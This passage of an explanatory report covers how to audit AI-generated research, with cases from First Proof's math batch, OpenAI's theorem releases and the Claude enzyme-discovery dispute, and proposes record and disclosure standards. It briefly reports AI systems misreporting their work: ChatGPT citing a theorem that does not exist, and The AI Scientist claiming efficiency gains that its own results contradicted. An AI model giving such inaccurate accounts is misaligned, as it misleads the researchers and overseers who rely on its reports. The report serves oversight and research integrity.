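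OpenAI disclosed most of this itself and said its process was "not as clean as we would like". The organisers had similar trouble with other entries. The Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* reports that AI systems solved at least six of the ten problems across all entrants, but that some answers were nearly impossible to vet and it was sometimes hard to tell how much the AI had done alone.

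### How the organisers ran the second batch

The organisers ran every test in the second batch themselves and accepted only systems that used publicly available models (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Three academic teams entered harnesses, which are programs that call public models many times, for instance to check and improve a draft.

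For each system, the organisers started a fresh cloud computer, loaded the code and the ten problems, and collected the answers within 24 hours. Nobody could give a system hints while it worked. Each entrant had to log the models' text inputs and outputs, and let the organisers publish its output and logs. The academic teams also had to release their code. Abouzaid and colleagues call the systems' autonomy "near-guaranteed", whereas in the first batch it was "not verified".

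The organisers also documented how the problems were selected. Contributors tried their problems on several public models, with a 30-minute limit and an arrangement that stopped the providers from keeping the text. None of those models solved any of the final ten problems. Two other candidate problems were excluded because a model found a quick route to the answer in existing papers. The ten problems are therefore harder for AI than a random sample of research questions, and a score of 50% on them doesn't mean that a system can solve half of research questions in general.

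Thirty specialists then judged 39 answers, with two or three reading each. They knew the systems only by animal names such as Ocelot and Badger. Editors combined the reports on each answer into a verdict of essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject, and counted the first two as passes. "Minor revisions" meant that a mathematician in the field could fix any error so reliably that nobody would need to review the correction.

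At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. Abouzaid and colleagues also published what each system spent on each problem, so it is possible to work out how much went on failures:

| System | Passed | Total cost | Spent on problems it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 of 9 | $3,186 | $1,945 (61%) |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 of 10 | $4,799 | $2,833 (59%) |
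| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 of 10 | $117 | $59 (50%) |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 of 10 | $1,014 | $899 (89%) |

ProofCouncil spent $951 on problem 4, which no system solved. A report that listed only its successes would have put its total cost at $1,241 instead of $3,186. ProofCouncil passed one more problem than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, at 27 times the cost, and might have passed another if errors from OpenAI's servers hadn't left it with no answer to problem 6. Momus also had technical faults, which its team reported. Some answers were hard to classify, so Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives ProofCouncil six or seven passes and ChatGPT four or five.

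The referees' reports show how uneven the answers were. ProofCouncil's proof for problem 5, on random fluctuations in heat equations, was correct and used a different approach from the human proof. ChatGPT's answer to problem 4 cited a theorem almost identical to the statement it had to prove, but the cited paper, an earlier one by the problem's contributor, contained no such theorem. A Lean checker would have rejected that answer because Lean does not accept an invented citation as a proof.

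### Borrowed arguments in correct proofs

Referees for the second batch had instructions not to mark a correct, comprehensible proof below "minor revisions", however bad its citations were, so a pass didn't mean that a system had given proper credit. The results show why it is useful to judge correctness and credit separately.

Problem 2 was a variant of a question about paper Möbius strips that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had recently answered in a published paper. Three systems passed, all by adapting Schwartz's argument. ProofCouncil followed Schwartz's paper line by line in places and reused its terminology and labels (B, T, D and H) without citing it. Moonshot cited two older papers on the subject but not Schwartz's. ChatGPT cited Schwartz's paper only as background to a different part of the proof. A human author who adapted the argument without crediting it could expect a journal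 to reject the paper.

The source of an idea is sometimes harder to identify. On problem 1, referees thought two of the systems might have drawn on work by the mathematician Turetsky, but they couldn't be sure from the answers. A log could show whether a system had downloaded Turetsky's paper while it worked, but not whether the underlying model had absorbed the idea in training, and asking the model may not reveal it either.

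The published logs also don't cover what happens inside the commercial model. Scientific American describes ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as several models in one opaque framework, so its internal drafts and checks stay with OpenAI. Outsiders therefore can't use the logs to find out how many proofs the system tried before returning one. This gap matters less for judging autonomy, since the organisers controlled everything that people put into the system.

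OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the project unrestricted donations, which went towards preparing problems and judging answers, not to the editors. The organisers planned a similar third batch for August to October 2026.

### Ten theorems and Navier–Stokes

OpenAI's releases that summer contained stronger mathematics but left out more of the record. On 1 August, Willison (2026) described ten results from an internal OpenAI model, on problems whose main result nobody had improved for at least a decade. OpenAI put the cost of each solution at under $2,000. The release included Lean proofs and the model's reconstruction of how each proof was developed, based on reasoning that the company kept private.

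Willison considered this decently transparent but wanted the prompts, and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A user of the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), quoted an unconfirmed claim that the team had tried about 500 problems. If the claim is true, the team solved 2% of them and could have spent as much as $1 million in total, compared with at most $20,000 on the ten successes.

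OpenAI gave a fuller account of its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September. Staff gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When some agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, staff moved others from the remaining Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. Staff switched to a newer version of the model partway through. They also used Codex to collect useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. It had a proof after 88 hours, and formalizing it in Lean took another 17.

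The agents wrote the proof, but people decided which problem deserved the effort and when to share ideas between groups. The Lean file doesn't record these decisions. OpenAI also reported work that hadn't produced the result. Its agents generated about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they tried, including about 130 billion on Navier–Stokes.

Outsiders were less satisfied about whose ideas the agents had used. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's system and another AI-assisted team both relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes questions over unpublished work by outside mathematicians. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the other team's work before publication, but it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from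 that team's use of its products had helped improve its models. A record of the 88-hour run wouldn't settle that question either, because any such influence would have happened in training.

### What the advisory group asked for

By 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's announcement *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, but the company had not yet decided how to release the results. It had approached some mathematicians about forming an external advisory board, but they instead set up an independent group with the same name as the announcement.

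The group, which calls itself AGMAI, has nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Nikhil Srivastava, who also helped to run First Proof's second batch. The members take no payment for the work. Hairer (2026), another member, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements.

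AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. The rest is for companies that continue anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a proof, the group wants that person to publish it and give talks on it in the usual way. If nobody understands it yet, the company should release a record of how the model produced it.

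For every result, the record should include the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. The company should also explain how it came to use AI on that problem. When it releases many results together, it should add a document explaining how it chose the problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" its models failed to solve. The count should cover only comparable problems because a company could otherwise raise its success rate by adding easy problems, or make its failures look excusable by adding hopeless ones.

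The group also wants companies to formalize as many proofs as possible in Lean. It asks for a separate "challenge file" with each formal proof, so that a tool called comparator can check the proof against the statement in that file. This makes it harder to prove a different statement from the one posed, although someone still has to confirm that the file matches the original problem.

### The release of 6 October

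A week later OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This is a much stronger claim of autonomy than OpenAI made in February. The process it described also differs from the Navier–Stokes project, where people steered thousands of agents.

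OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the company drew on the group's advice. The release followed some of it closely and some only in part:

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI released |
|---|---|
| Name of the model | The announcement calls it "an internal frontier model" |
| Prompts for each result | Prompts for ten |
| Summarised reasoning for each result | Summaries for ten |
| Time taken and estimated cost | Estimates of computing, in hours of ChatGPT Pro use |
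| Lean proofs as far as possible | Complete ones for 42%, with more promised |
| How the company chose the problems | Not covered in the announcement |
| Number of comparable problems the model failed on | A total of about 4,000 problems attempted |
| A repository that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, while it looks for alternatives |
| Thorough citations and readable papers | A procedure for corrections and citations, with improvements promised for later releases |
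| No testing on closed models | Testing continues |

The ten summaries are the part of the record that falls furthest short of what the group wanted. They cover about 3% of the problems, so readers have no prompt to check the single-prompt claim against for the other 362. Leech and colleagues also object to calling these texts "reasoning traces", since each is a compressed summary of the model's attempts. OpenAI's announcement does call them summaries. A summary may help a mathematician understand a proof, but an auditor can't tell from it which failed approaches it omits.

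The computing figures also leave out failed attempts. The average result used about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. The model tried nearly eleven problems for each one in the release, so if each failure used as much computing, the total would be about 32 hours per released result. Failures may have used more if the model kept going until it reached a limit, or less if it stopped early. Computing use also varied widely between results. The result on the zeta function didn't come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer from this that it needed far more computing.

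### From 9.3% to 45%

The most informative number in the release is probably the number of attempts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. The success rate is therefore

372 / 4,000 = 9.3%

According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI considers 63% of the 372 problems fully solved, with special cases solved in another 27%. That is about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the 4,000 problems attempted. Dividing the 722 manuscripts by 4,000 would give 18%, but this would count many problems more than once.

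A 9.3% success rate is remarkably high for open research problems. But someone who had seen only the 372 successes might expect the model to solve most such problems. The overall rate is a much better guide to how it would do on the next one.

Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two rates may not cover the same problems. If they did, the model would have solved about 1,800 of the 4,000, and OpenAI would have held back more than 1,400 results.

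The gap is easier to explain if the 45% came from a shorter list. Suppose OpenAI first tried 500 problems that looked promising and solved 45% of them, or 225. If it then tried 3,500 others and solved 4.2%, or 147, the total would be 372. This example is hypothetical, but it shows that both rates could be accurate without the model getting worse. OpenAI might also have counted partial solutions differently the second time.

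An overseer could settle the matter with the two lists of problems, evidence that OpenAI finalized each list before seeing the results, and OpenAI's rule for counting a problem as solved.

### Corrections after publication

Most of the manuscripts came without a complete Lean proof, so people had to check them. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The repository's change history is public, so readers can see that earlier versions existed.

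The proofs that did have Lean certificates needed a different check, of whether their formal statements matched the original problems. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this. A public list of who had checked which of the more than 150 statements would save mathematicians from repeating each other's work.

Readers also need to know which results depend on others. The release includes a 62-page proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, the question of whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other papers in the release. If OpenAI had to withdraw either paper, the links in a provenance record would let readers see that the Hilbert proof depends on it.

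### Objections to the release

The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) objected to the whole exercise, calling the release "a demonstration of power" and urging mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It argued that mathematicians hadn't asked for this work, and that OpenAI had claimed legitimacy from the advisory group while ignoring the group's first request, which was to stop testing advanced problems on closed models.

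The second point is hard to dispute. OpenAI consulted the group about how to publish and followed some of its advice, but that is different from having its approval to do the work. OpenAI defends continued testing by saying it needs to evaluate its models on mathematics and other sciences to develop tools for those fields faster. It has also promised to pay for workshops and conferences where mathematicians can study the results.

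Better records would answer only some of these objections. Even if OpenAI published every prompt and failed attempt, AHM would presumably still object that a company had released more than 700 files that people didn't yet understand. AGMAI shares part of this concern, so it wants companies to fund the work of understanding the proofs but let mathematicians direct it.

The closed model also limits what outsiders can verify. In the second batch of First Proof, anyone with the money could rerun the academic teams' code on the same public models and see how often it succeeded. When OpenAI published the October results, only its own staff could run such a test on the model that had produced them. OpenAI said it was working to release that model responsibly.

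## The dispute over Claude's CRISPR-like enzyme discovery

A Lean file can't show whose ideas a proof drew on, and a similar question came up in biology in September 2026. Anthropic announced that a large team of Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in viruses. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that his unpublished work already described the system and that he had shared this work with Claude. Both sides accept that the DNA pattern exists but disagree about how Anthropic came to find it.

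### What the agents found

Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Anthropic's agents searched for unusual ones and found a family in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for the enzyme is beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble a CRISPR array, which stores the guides that direct the CRISPR gene-editing tool to its target. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

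*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search using figures from Anthropic's preprint. The team gave Claude Mythos 5 a single research brief to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters (groups of similar proteins). One agent planned and ran each task, and a second reviewed it. The search took 21.5 hours and 949 agent sessions, with no human input along the way. The agents scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review.

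ART came from a side investigation. An agent was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme when it wrote that it could see a repeat pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, the agent counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched published research.

Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that the virus turns the array into distinct short RNAs. They haven't shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does, so the discovery is a pattern in DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, but Anthropic believes nobody had spotted the array or the partner protein before Claude did. Those two parts are therefore the ones to look for when comparing ART with the Copenhagen work.

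### What each side has said

Anthropic wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) that Claude had "autonomously discovered" the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Recul reports that Anthropic credits its staff only with the initial prompt and the later laboratory work.

Mestre used Claude extensively during his doctorate and kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private account. *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado* (Martínez Ron, 2026) reports that he says he described the system in 2022, under a headline saying he suspects that AI has stolen his ideas. He was more careful when he spoke to CNN. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) quotes him as calling ART "essentially the same finding" as the Copenhagen work. He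 did not allege that Anthropic had deliberately copied it, and said he couldn't demonstrate that it had. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them, as The Irish Times (2026) reported in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, an article reprinted from The New York Times. The company did not respond to CNN's later request for comment.

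Anthropic posted the preprint on bioRxiv on 11 October. By 28 October, it had revised its announcement page, and the summary there now describes ART as "an enzyme system whose function is still unknown". Nobody appears to have published a comparison of ART with Mestre's drafts.

### Tracing an idea

Ideas are much harder to trace than results. A recorder can log the file and script behind the table in the tutoring study, but the idea of leaving out the late joiners could have come from a paper, a colleague's remark or something the model absorbed in training. A model's answer doesn't link back to the texts that shaped it, and a person may also forget where they first heard something.

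Similar findings are weak evidence of copying in this case. Two groups that look at the same viruses will describe the same repeats because the repeats are in the DNA. Shared arbitrary choices are stronger evidence, as when ProofCouncil reused the labels from Schwartz's paper on Möbius strips. Copying would be more likely if ART's description shared a mistake with Mestre's drafts or set the same unusual boundaries for the enzyme family.

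Philosophers also ask whether an AI system can make a discovery at all. Duede and Friedman argue in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* that discovery depends on successfully dealing with gaps in knowledge, and that a discoverer doesn't need capacities such as awareness of its own thinking. If they are right, an overseer needs to know how large the gap was when the search began, but doesn't have to decide whether Claude understood the repeats. The gap would be much smaller if the brief had mentioned repeats or if the model had already learned of the Copenhagen work.

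### Four explanations and the records that would test them

The agents may have found ART independently, people may have steered them towards it, information may have leaked from Mestre's account, or the agents may have pieced it together from public sources. More than one of these could be true. A different record bears on each:

| Explanation | Records that would test it | What is public |
|---|---|---|
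| Independent discovery | Transcripts of all 949 sessions | Totals for the run and short quotations from an agent |
| Human steering | The full brief, the instructions built into the agents' software, earlier searches, and staff messages about the project | Descriptions of the brief |
| Leaked information | Access logs for Mestre's account, and records of the text used to train Mythos 5 | Anthropic's denial |
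| Public sources | The agents' literature searches, and the published papers in the training data | The preprint and its references |

The best evidence for independent discovery is the account of the agent that noticed the repeats. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues cite the session transcripts for this account in their Anthropic preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They also examined Mythos 5's internal signals and attribute its behaviour to specific ones that respond to repeated DNA. This suggests that the model was reacting to the sequence in front of it. It doesn't show whether the model already had a reason to find such repeats interesting, because the signals could respond to the repeats either way.

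Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the full transcripts. It may want to keep them private because they contain 18 other reports, some of which could be leads for its laboratory. But those reports would help an overseer judge the claim. If most of them were mistaken or described known systems, much of the credit would belong to whoever recognised that ART was worth testing.

Human steering could have happened before the search began, even if nobody intervened during the 21.5 hours. Yoon and colleagues chose reverse transcriptases as their test case. Their introduction explains that in bacteria and similar organisms, these enzymes often occur with a partner protein and RNAs that don't code for proteins. ART fits that description. The team knew roughly where to look, which is consistent with both "high-level direction" and Mestre's suspicion that a lot of prior knowledge went into the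 search. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told CNN that AI systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". Four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

Yoon and colleagues argue that ordinary software finds only the features its designers specify, while their agents noticed repeats next to the enzyme that nobody had asked them to find. Even one instruction to look for such repeats would undermine that argument. It could be in the brief, the agents' software or notes from an earlier search, so an overseer would need all three to rule it out. Staff messages would also help, but they probably discuss unrelated projects too, which gives the company a reason to keep them private.

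A leak could have followed either of two routes, and Anthropic denies both. The first is training. An auditor could start by comparing the date Mestre first shared the work with Claude to the date Anthropic stopped adding text to the training data for Mythos 5. If Mestre shared it after that, the model can't have learned it from him in training. Otherwise, the auditor could search the training data for distinctive phrases from the drafts, although this might miss a paraphrase. The auditor should also ask whether "user transcripts" includes summaries and other data made from conversations, such as the de-identified data at issue in the Navier–Stokes dispute.

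The second possible route is that someone at Anthropic could have read Mestre's account and used it to write the brief. Access logs should show who opened the account and when. An entry by a member of the biology team would disprove the company's statement, but an empty log would support it only if the log recorded every way of reading the account. Such logs contain private information about customers, and training records are commercially sensitive and full of other people's text. Mestre could consent to a search of his own account, and someone both sides trusted could examine the rest in confidence.

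Public sources are the most ordinary explanation and may well account for part of the discovery. The enzyme was already in the literature, and Mythos 5 had presumably learned a lot about reverse transcriptases and CRISPR arrays from published papers. The agent also searched the literature before filing its report. If it noticed the repeats before searching, as Constantin describes, the idea can't have come from the search. The time stamps in the transcript would confirm the order.

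Mestre's side of the record is also private. Releasing unpublished drafts could help a researcher's competitors or complicate later publication. But as Recul points out, outsiders cannot compare the two bodies of evidence without them.

### The Discovery Certification Protocol

Another way to investigate a claim of discovery is to see whether other agents reach the same result from the same starting point. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, September 2026) proposed a formal version of this, the Discovery Certification Protocol, for research whose result can be scored, such as a program or a set of predictions.

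The protocol first checks that the result is a useful improvement on a baseline, using data the agent hasn't seen. Auditors then start several fresh agents with the same model, tools, budget and background information, plus every web page the original agent read. They withhold the history of the original run and don't let the new agents take any measurements. A new agent recovers the result if it scores about as well as the original by any valid method. One recovery is enough to reject the claim that the original agent needed its own experiments to reach the result. An optional third stage compares agents that get true feedback on their experiments with agents that get uninformative replies.

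Ning and colleagues tried this on two real datasets, one about yacht hulls and one about radar signals. For each dataset, an agent had to work out how four yes-or-no data-processing choices affected a prediction model. The agent started with the results for two of the 16 possible combinations, measured eight more and predicted the other six. On the yacht data, its completed table scored 0.768 out of 1, so a new agent needed at least 0.718 to count as having recovered the result. The best of 96 new agents scored 0.464. None of the 96 agents in the radar test recovered that result either.

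Zero recoveries doesn't mean that recovery is impossible. Suppose each new agent has a probability p of success, independently of the others. All 96 then fail with probability (1 − p)^96. To get an upper bound at 99% confidence, Ning and colleagues find the value of p at which this probability is only 1%:

(1 − p)^96 = 0.01

p = 1 − 0.01^(1/96) ≈ 0.0468

If the true success rate were higher than 4.68%, the chance of 96 failures in a row would have been less than 1%. The protocol required an upper bound on the success rate of at most 5%, which takes at least 90 attempts without a recovery. To bring the bound below 1%, the auditors would need 459 such attempts.

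The auditors could easily miss a rare route to the result. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of at least one recovery in 96 attempts would be 1 − 0.99^96, or about 62%, so they would miss it about 38% of the time.

The test was also fairly easy to pass. The original agent's table included eight measured values that the new agents had to guess, so few of them were likely to catch up. Ning and colleagues ran the audits themselves and issued no formal certificates, which would require an independent authority. They also found that repeating the full process didn't reliably produce the same results. When new agents could take measurements, only 9 of 30 reached the original score on the yacht data and 16 of 30 on the radar data.

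### Repeating the enzyme search

An auditor could adapt the protocol to ART by running the search again with the same brief, database, model and software. ART has no natural score, so the auditor would have to decide what counts as a recovery, such as a report that identifies the enzyme, the partner gene and the array. The agents would need access to the whole DNA database, because Anthropic claims that the brief and the database were enough.

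In the yacht test, a recovery would have counted against the original agent, because it would have shown that its measurements were unnecessary. But a recovery of ART would help Anthropic, because it would show that the agents could find the system without anyone guiding them during the search. If 30 of 96 searches found it, Mestre's preferred explanation would look weaker, provided that the brief contained no hints. If staff had refined the brief after earlier searches, every repeat would benefit from what they had learned.

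If none of the 96 searches found ART, the chance of finding it in one search would probably be below 4.7%. That could mean Anthropic left out some human guidance, or that the original search was lucky, which is plausible for a finding that came from a side path. The test couldn't show which, but it would give an overseer a good reason to ask for the staff messages.

The 96 repeats would also take a lot of compute, about 20.7 billion tokens if each used as many as the original search's 215.6 million. An auditor who only wanted to know whether the brief could be enough could stop at the first repeat that recovered the finding.

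To test for a leak through training, the auditor would need to repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first shared the work. Mythos 5 would not do, because every copy of it learned the same things. If the older model found ART, the discovery could be explained without a leak, though one could still have happened. If the older model failed, it might simply be less capable. The auditor would also have to block web pages about ART, which has been public since 23 September. Ning and colleagues warn that an audit using knowledge from after publication measures only whether agents can recover the result today.

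They also treat historical priority as a separate question, which repeated searches could not answer. If Mestre has files from 2022 that describe the array and the partner gene, he had the finding first, even if all 96 searches also found ART.

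## What to record, and how an overseer would check it

A research team has to decide what to record before it starts work, because nobody can log an attempt after deleting it. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) ranks AI-assisted projects by openness, and researchers can reach its "Traceable" level only if they plan for it from the start. At that level, they publish the raw data, every processing step, a change history for each file and the full transcript of their prompts. They also publish a "supervision log" of the steps they took without AI, which an automatic recorder would miss.

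*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that keeps this kind of record as it works. It commits each plan before running the experiments that depend on it. Its files list every input from a person or from the agent managing the project, every call to a language model with the reply and cost, and every claim with its evidence. One command regenerates the reported numbers and figures without calling a model, so a reviewer can check them cheaply. The agent writes all of this in its own folder, so an overseer would also want timestamps from an outside source.

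### A record specification

The table sets out what an overseer would need from a project in which AI does much of the work.

| Field | What to keep | Manipulation it exposes | Manipulation that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan fixed in advance | Hypothesis, main analysis and stopping rule, with an outside timestamp | Presenting the best of 20 analyses as the planned one | Trying the analysis secretly before registering it |
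| Model and settings | Exact version, temperature, reasoning effort and agent software | Crediting one model with another's result | Changes a provider makes without renaming the model |
| Full prompts and context | Every instruction, file, saved note and web page the model could read | Telling the agent which result to find | Use of ideas the model absorbed in training |
| Every sample | All the model's replies, including rejected ones | Publishing the best of several answers as the only one | Replies from an unlogged account |
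| Code and outputs | Each version of each script, and the files it read and wrote | Inventing numbers or quietly changing the data | Altering the data before the first logged step |
| Every candidate's score | Validation and test results for all candidates | Choosing the winner by its test score | Leaving a candidate out of the log |
| Selection rule and who applied it | The rule, its date, and the person or program that used it | Changing the rule after seeing the results | Writing a rule vague enough to fit any choice |
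| Human interventions | Each hint, correction, restart and approval | Claiming that a model worked alone | Giving help by telephone |
| Aborted runs | Start, stop, last result and reason for stopping | Dropping runs that were going badly | Giving a false reason for stopping |
| Cost | Computing time, tokens and money for the whole project, with the provider's bill | Hiding runs, or leaving failures out of a cost claim | Using another account or a private computer |

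A plan is most useful when it can make a team do something it would rather not do. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing*, describe a project whose pre-registered test returned "No-Go". The team had frozen its stopping rule beforehand, so the work ended even though the people running it wanted to continue. Zhou and Yu also record what each of their measures can't detect before using it. This is one case, and they call their observations provisional.

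A record of the agent's context is easy to leave incomplete. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the agent had a separate configuration folder, so it couldn't see its user's saved notes or earlier conversations. It was also told not to read the folders of earlier runs, but the software didn't block access to them. An overseer would need a list of the files the agent opened to know whether it had obeyed.

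Researchers may also forget to count aborted runs, since these have no final score. If someone stops a training run halfway because its score is lagging, that is still a failed attempt. Siow and colleagues' auditing agents check whether unfavourable results, including unfinished runs, appear both in the report and in its headline conclusions.

Storing the text takes little space. At about four characters per token, ten million tokens take up 40 megabytes, provided that the log doesn't save the same context again with every call. Trained models need much more, about 80 gigabytes for forty models with a billion parameters each, at two bytes per parameter. A team that can't store that much could keep each model's individual answers to the test questions, which take up a few kilobytes. An auditor could recompute the scores from these answers, but couldn't confirm that the model had given them.

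### An invented audit

In this invented example, a company publishes a paper about a program that detects dangerous requests to a chatbot. An AI agent wrote the code and trained 40 versions of the program. The paper reports the version from run 27, which classified 86.2% of 1,000 test requests correctly. It also gives 82.8% for an older method, a figure copied from an earlier publication. The company's timestamped plan required the agent to choose the run with the best validation score.

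An outside auditor receives the log and the saved models. With the company's permission, the auditor also gets records from the cloud provider that rented out the computers.

The provider's records show 46 jobs. The auditor matches them to the log by job number and start time, and finds that six have no entry. Three of these stopped within two minutes because they ran out of memory, which is common. The other three ran as long as a full training run. Their saved models are still in the company's storage account and are new versions of the older method.

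The auditor re-scores all 43 saved candidate models on a separate copy of the validation and test data. The scores in the log are correct, so the company hasn't fabricated any.

**Checking the selection rule.** The auditor then applies the planned rule:

| Model | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Run 12, best on validation | 84.9% | 83.4% |
| Run 27, reported in the paper | 83.6% | 86.2% |
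| Older method, best of three unlogged runs on validation | 84.1% | 83.9% |

The rule selects run 12. Run 27 ranked ninth on validation but had the best test score, and the log shows that the lead researcher chose it the day after the test scores came in. The paper should have reported 83.4%, which turns its claimed lead of 3.4 points over the older method into a deficit of 0.5 points. With 1,000 test requests, one standard deviation is about 1.2 points, so the auditor can't tell which method is better.

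The six extra runs barely change how large a lead luck alone would produce. The best of 40 equally good runs would beat their average by 2.16 standard deviations, and the best of 46 by 2.22. The mismatch matters because it led the auditor to the results for the older method. The company might say that those three runs belonged to another project, and that could be true, but the paper's comparison would still be out of date.

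Now suppose the provider lets the auditor inspect only 20 of the 46 records, and the auditor chooses them at random. The auditor misses all six unlogged runs only if every one of them is among the 26 unopened records. The probability of this is

(26/46) × (25/45) × (24/44) × (23/43) × (22/42) × (21/41) ≈ 0.025

An auditor who checks 20 records at random has about a 98% chance of finding at least one unlogged run. But the auditor would learn little from a crashed job, and the chance of finding at least one of the three full-length runs is only 83%. If there were only one unlogged run, the chance of finding it would be 43%. These figures don't apply if the company picks the 20 records, and no sample would reveal a run on a different provider's computers.

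### Proposals for disclosing AI use

Several groups have proposed standard records of AI use. Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026), in *Inspectable AI for Science*, want researchers to treat their AI use as a research object, a package of files that others can inspect like a dataset. The package records the model and its settings, the prompts, the outputs, and people's edits, and a one-page "inspection card" summarises it. They demonstrate this on a literature review that a small language model drafted from people's reading notes, but they have not yet tested whether the package helps reviewers.

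To keep the work manageable, Binkyte and colleagues would let researchers leave out "ephemeral or exploratory uses" that did not materially influence the reported results. In the tutoring study, a researcher could use this exception to omit the 19 discarded analyses as exploration, even though the choice of the fourteenth analysis depended on them.

Muellerklein's *TRACE* is open-source software that runs beside an AI tool and logs decisions about methods. Each entry records whether a person or the AI proposed an approach, whether anyone had asked for the suggestion, and whether it was accepted, revised or rejected. In five projects at the University of California, Berkeley, people and AI proposed decisions at roughly equal rates, and people corrected or overrode the AI in just over 12% of cases. Muellerklein presents this rate as a measure of the AI's reliability, but a low rate could also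 mean that people rarely checked its work.

*TRACE* would preserve a rejected suggestion to exclude the late joiners, but not necessarily the p-value if the agent had already tried that analysis.

The World Conference on Research Integrity is developing a standard for reporting AI use in journal articles. *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026) sets out the draft for the second of three consultations, which ran from July to October. Authors would disclose AI use if another researcher in the field would reasonably need to know about it to judge the work. They would choose from 18 categories, such as "quantitative data analysis". One option under discussion is to require authors to say so if none of their AI use meets this test, because silence can currently mean either that they had nothing to disclose or that they never considered the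 question.

The tutoring researcher could comply by stating that an AI agent analysed the data. The draft has no category for rejected analyses. Weaver and colleagues also report disagreement over whether authors should describe how they checked the AI's work, which some people consider too burdensome.

*Beyond 'We Used ChatGPT'* (Mohiyeddini, 2026) proposes an AI provenance passport with a short public summary, machine-readable details and restricted evidence for auditors. Riskier or more autonomous uses would need fuller records. The passport would cover what happened to the AI's outputs, which could include rejected ones. Reviewers and editors would also need passports for their own AI use. Mohiyeddini accepts that provenance can't prevent deliberate misconduct, and wants trials to measure how long the passports take to complete and how accurate they are.

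Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, want each claim in the finished report linked to its evidence, because searching a log of actions can take an overseer hours. In one case they describe, The AI Scientist wrote that it had made training more efficient, although its own results showed 23% more computation and 18% more running time. They propose measuring the share of claims with a complete trail to the evidence, the share of citations that support their claims, the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses, and the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

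The tutoring paper would do well on these measures. Its one claim has a complete trail back to table 14, which supports it. The 19 other tables would count as conflicting evidence only if someone had recorded them.

| Proposal | Main requirement | Rejected candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Binkyte and colleagues: AI as a Research Object | Settings, prompts, outputs and human edits | Included, unless the researcher treats them as exploratory |
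| *TRACE* | Who proposed each decision and how it was resolved | Rejected suggestions, but not necessarily their results |
| Weaver and colleagues: reporting standard | The tasks in which AI had a substantial influence | Not requested |
| Mohiyeddini: provenance passport | The AI's role, data, outputs, checks and safeguards | Possible, but not an explicit requirement |
| Rasheed and colleagues: claim-level auditability | Evidence for each claim, and conflicts between sources | Not requested |

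None of the five explicitly requires both every candidate's score and the rule for choosing among them. AGMAI comes closer to what an overseer needs by asking AI companies how many comparable problems their models failed to solve.

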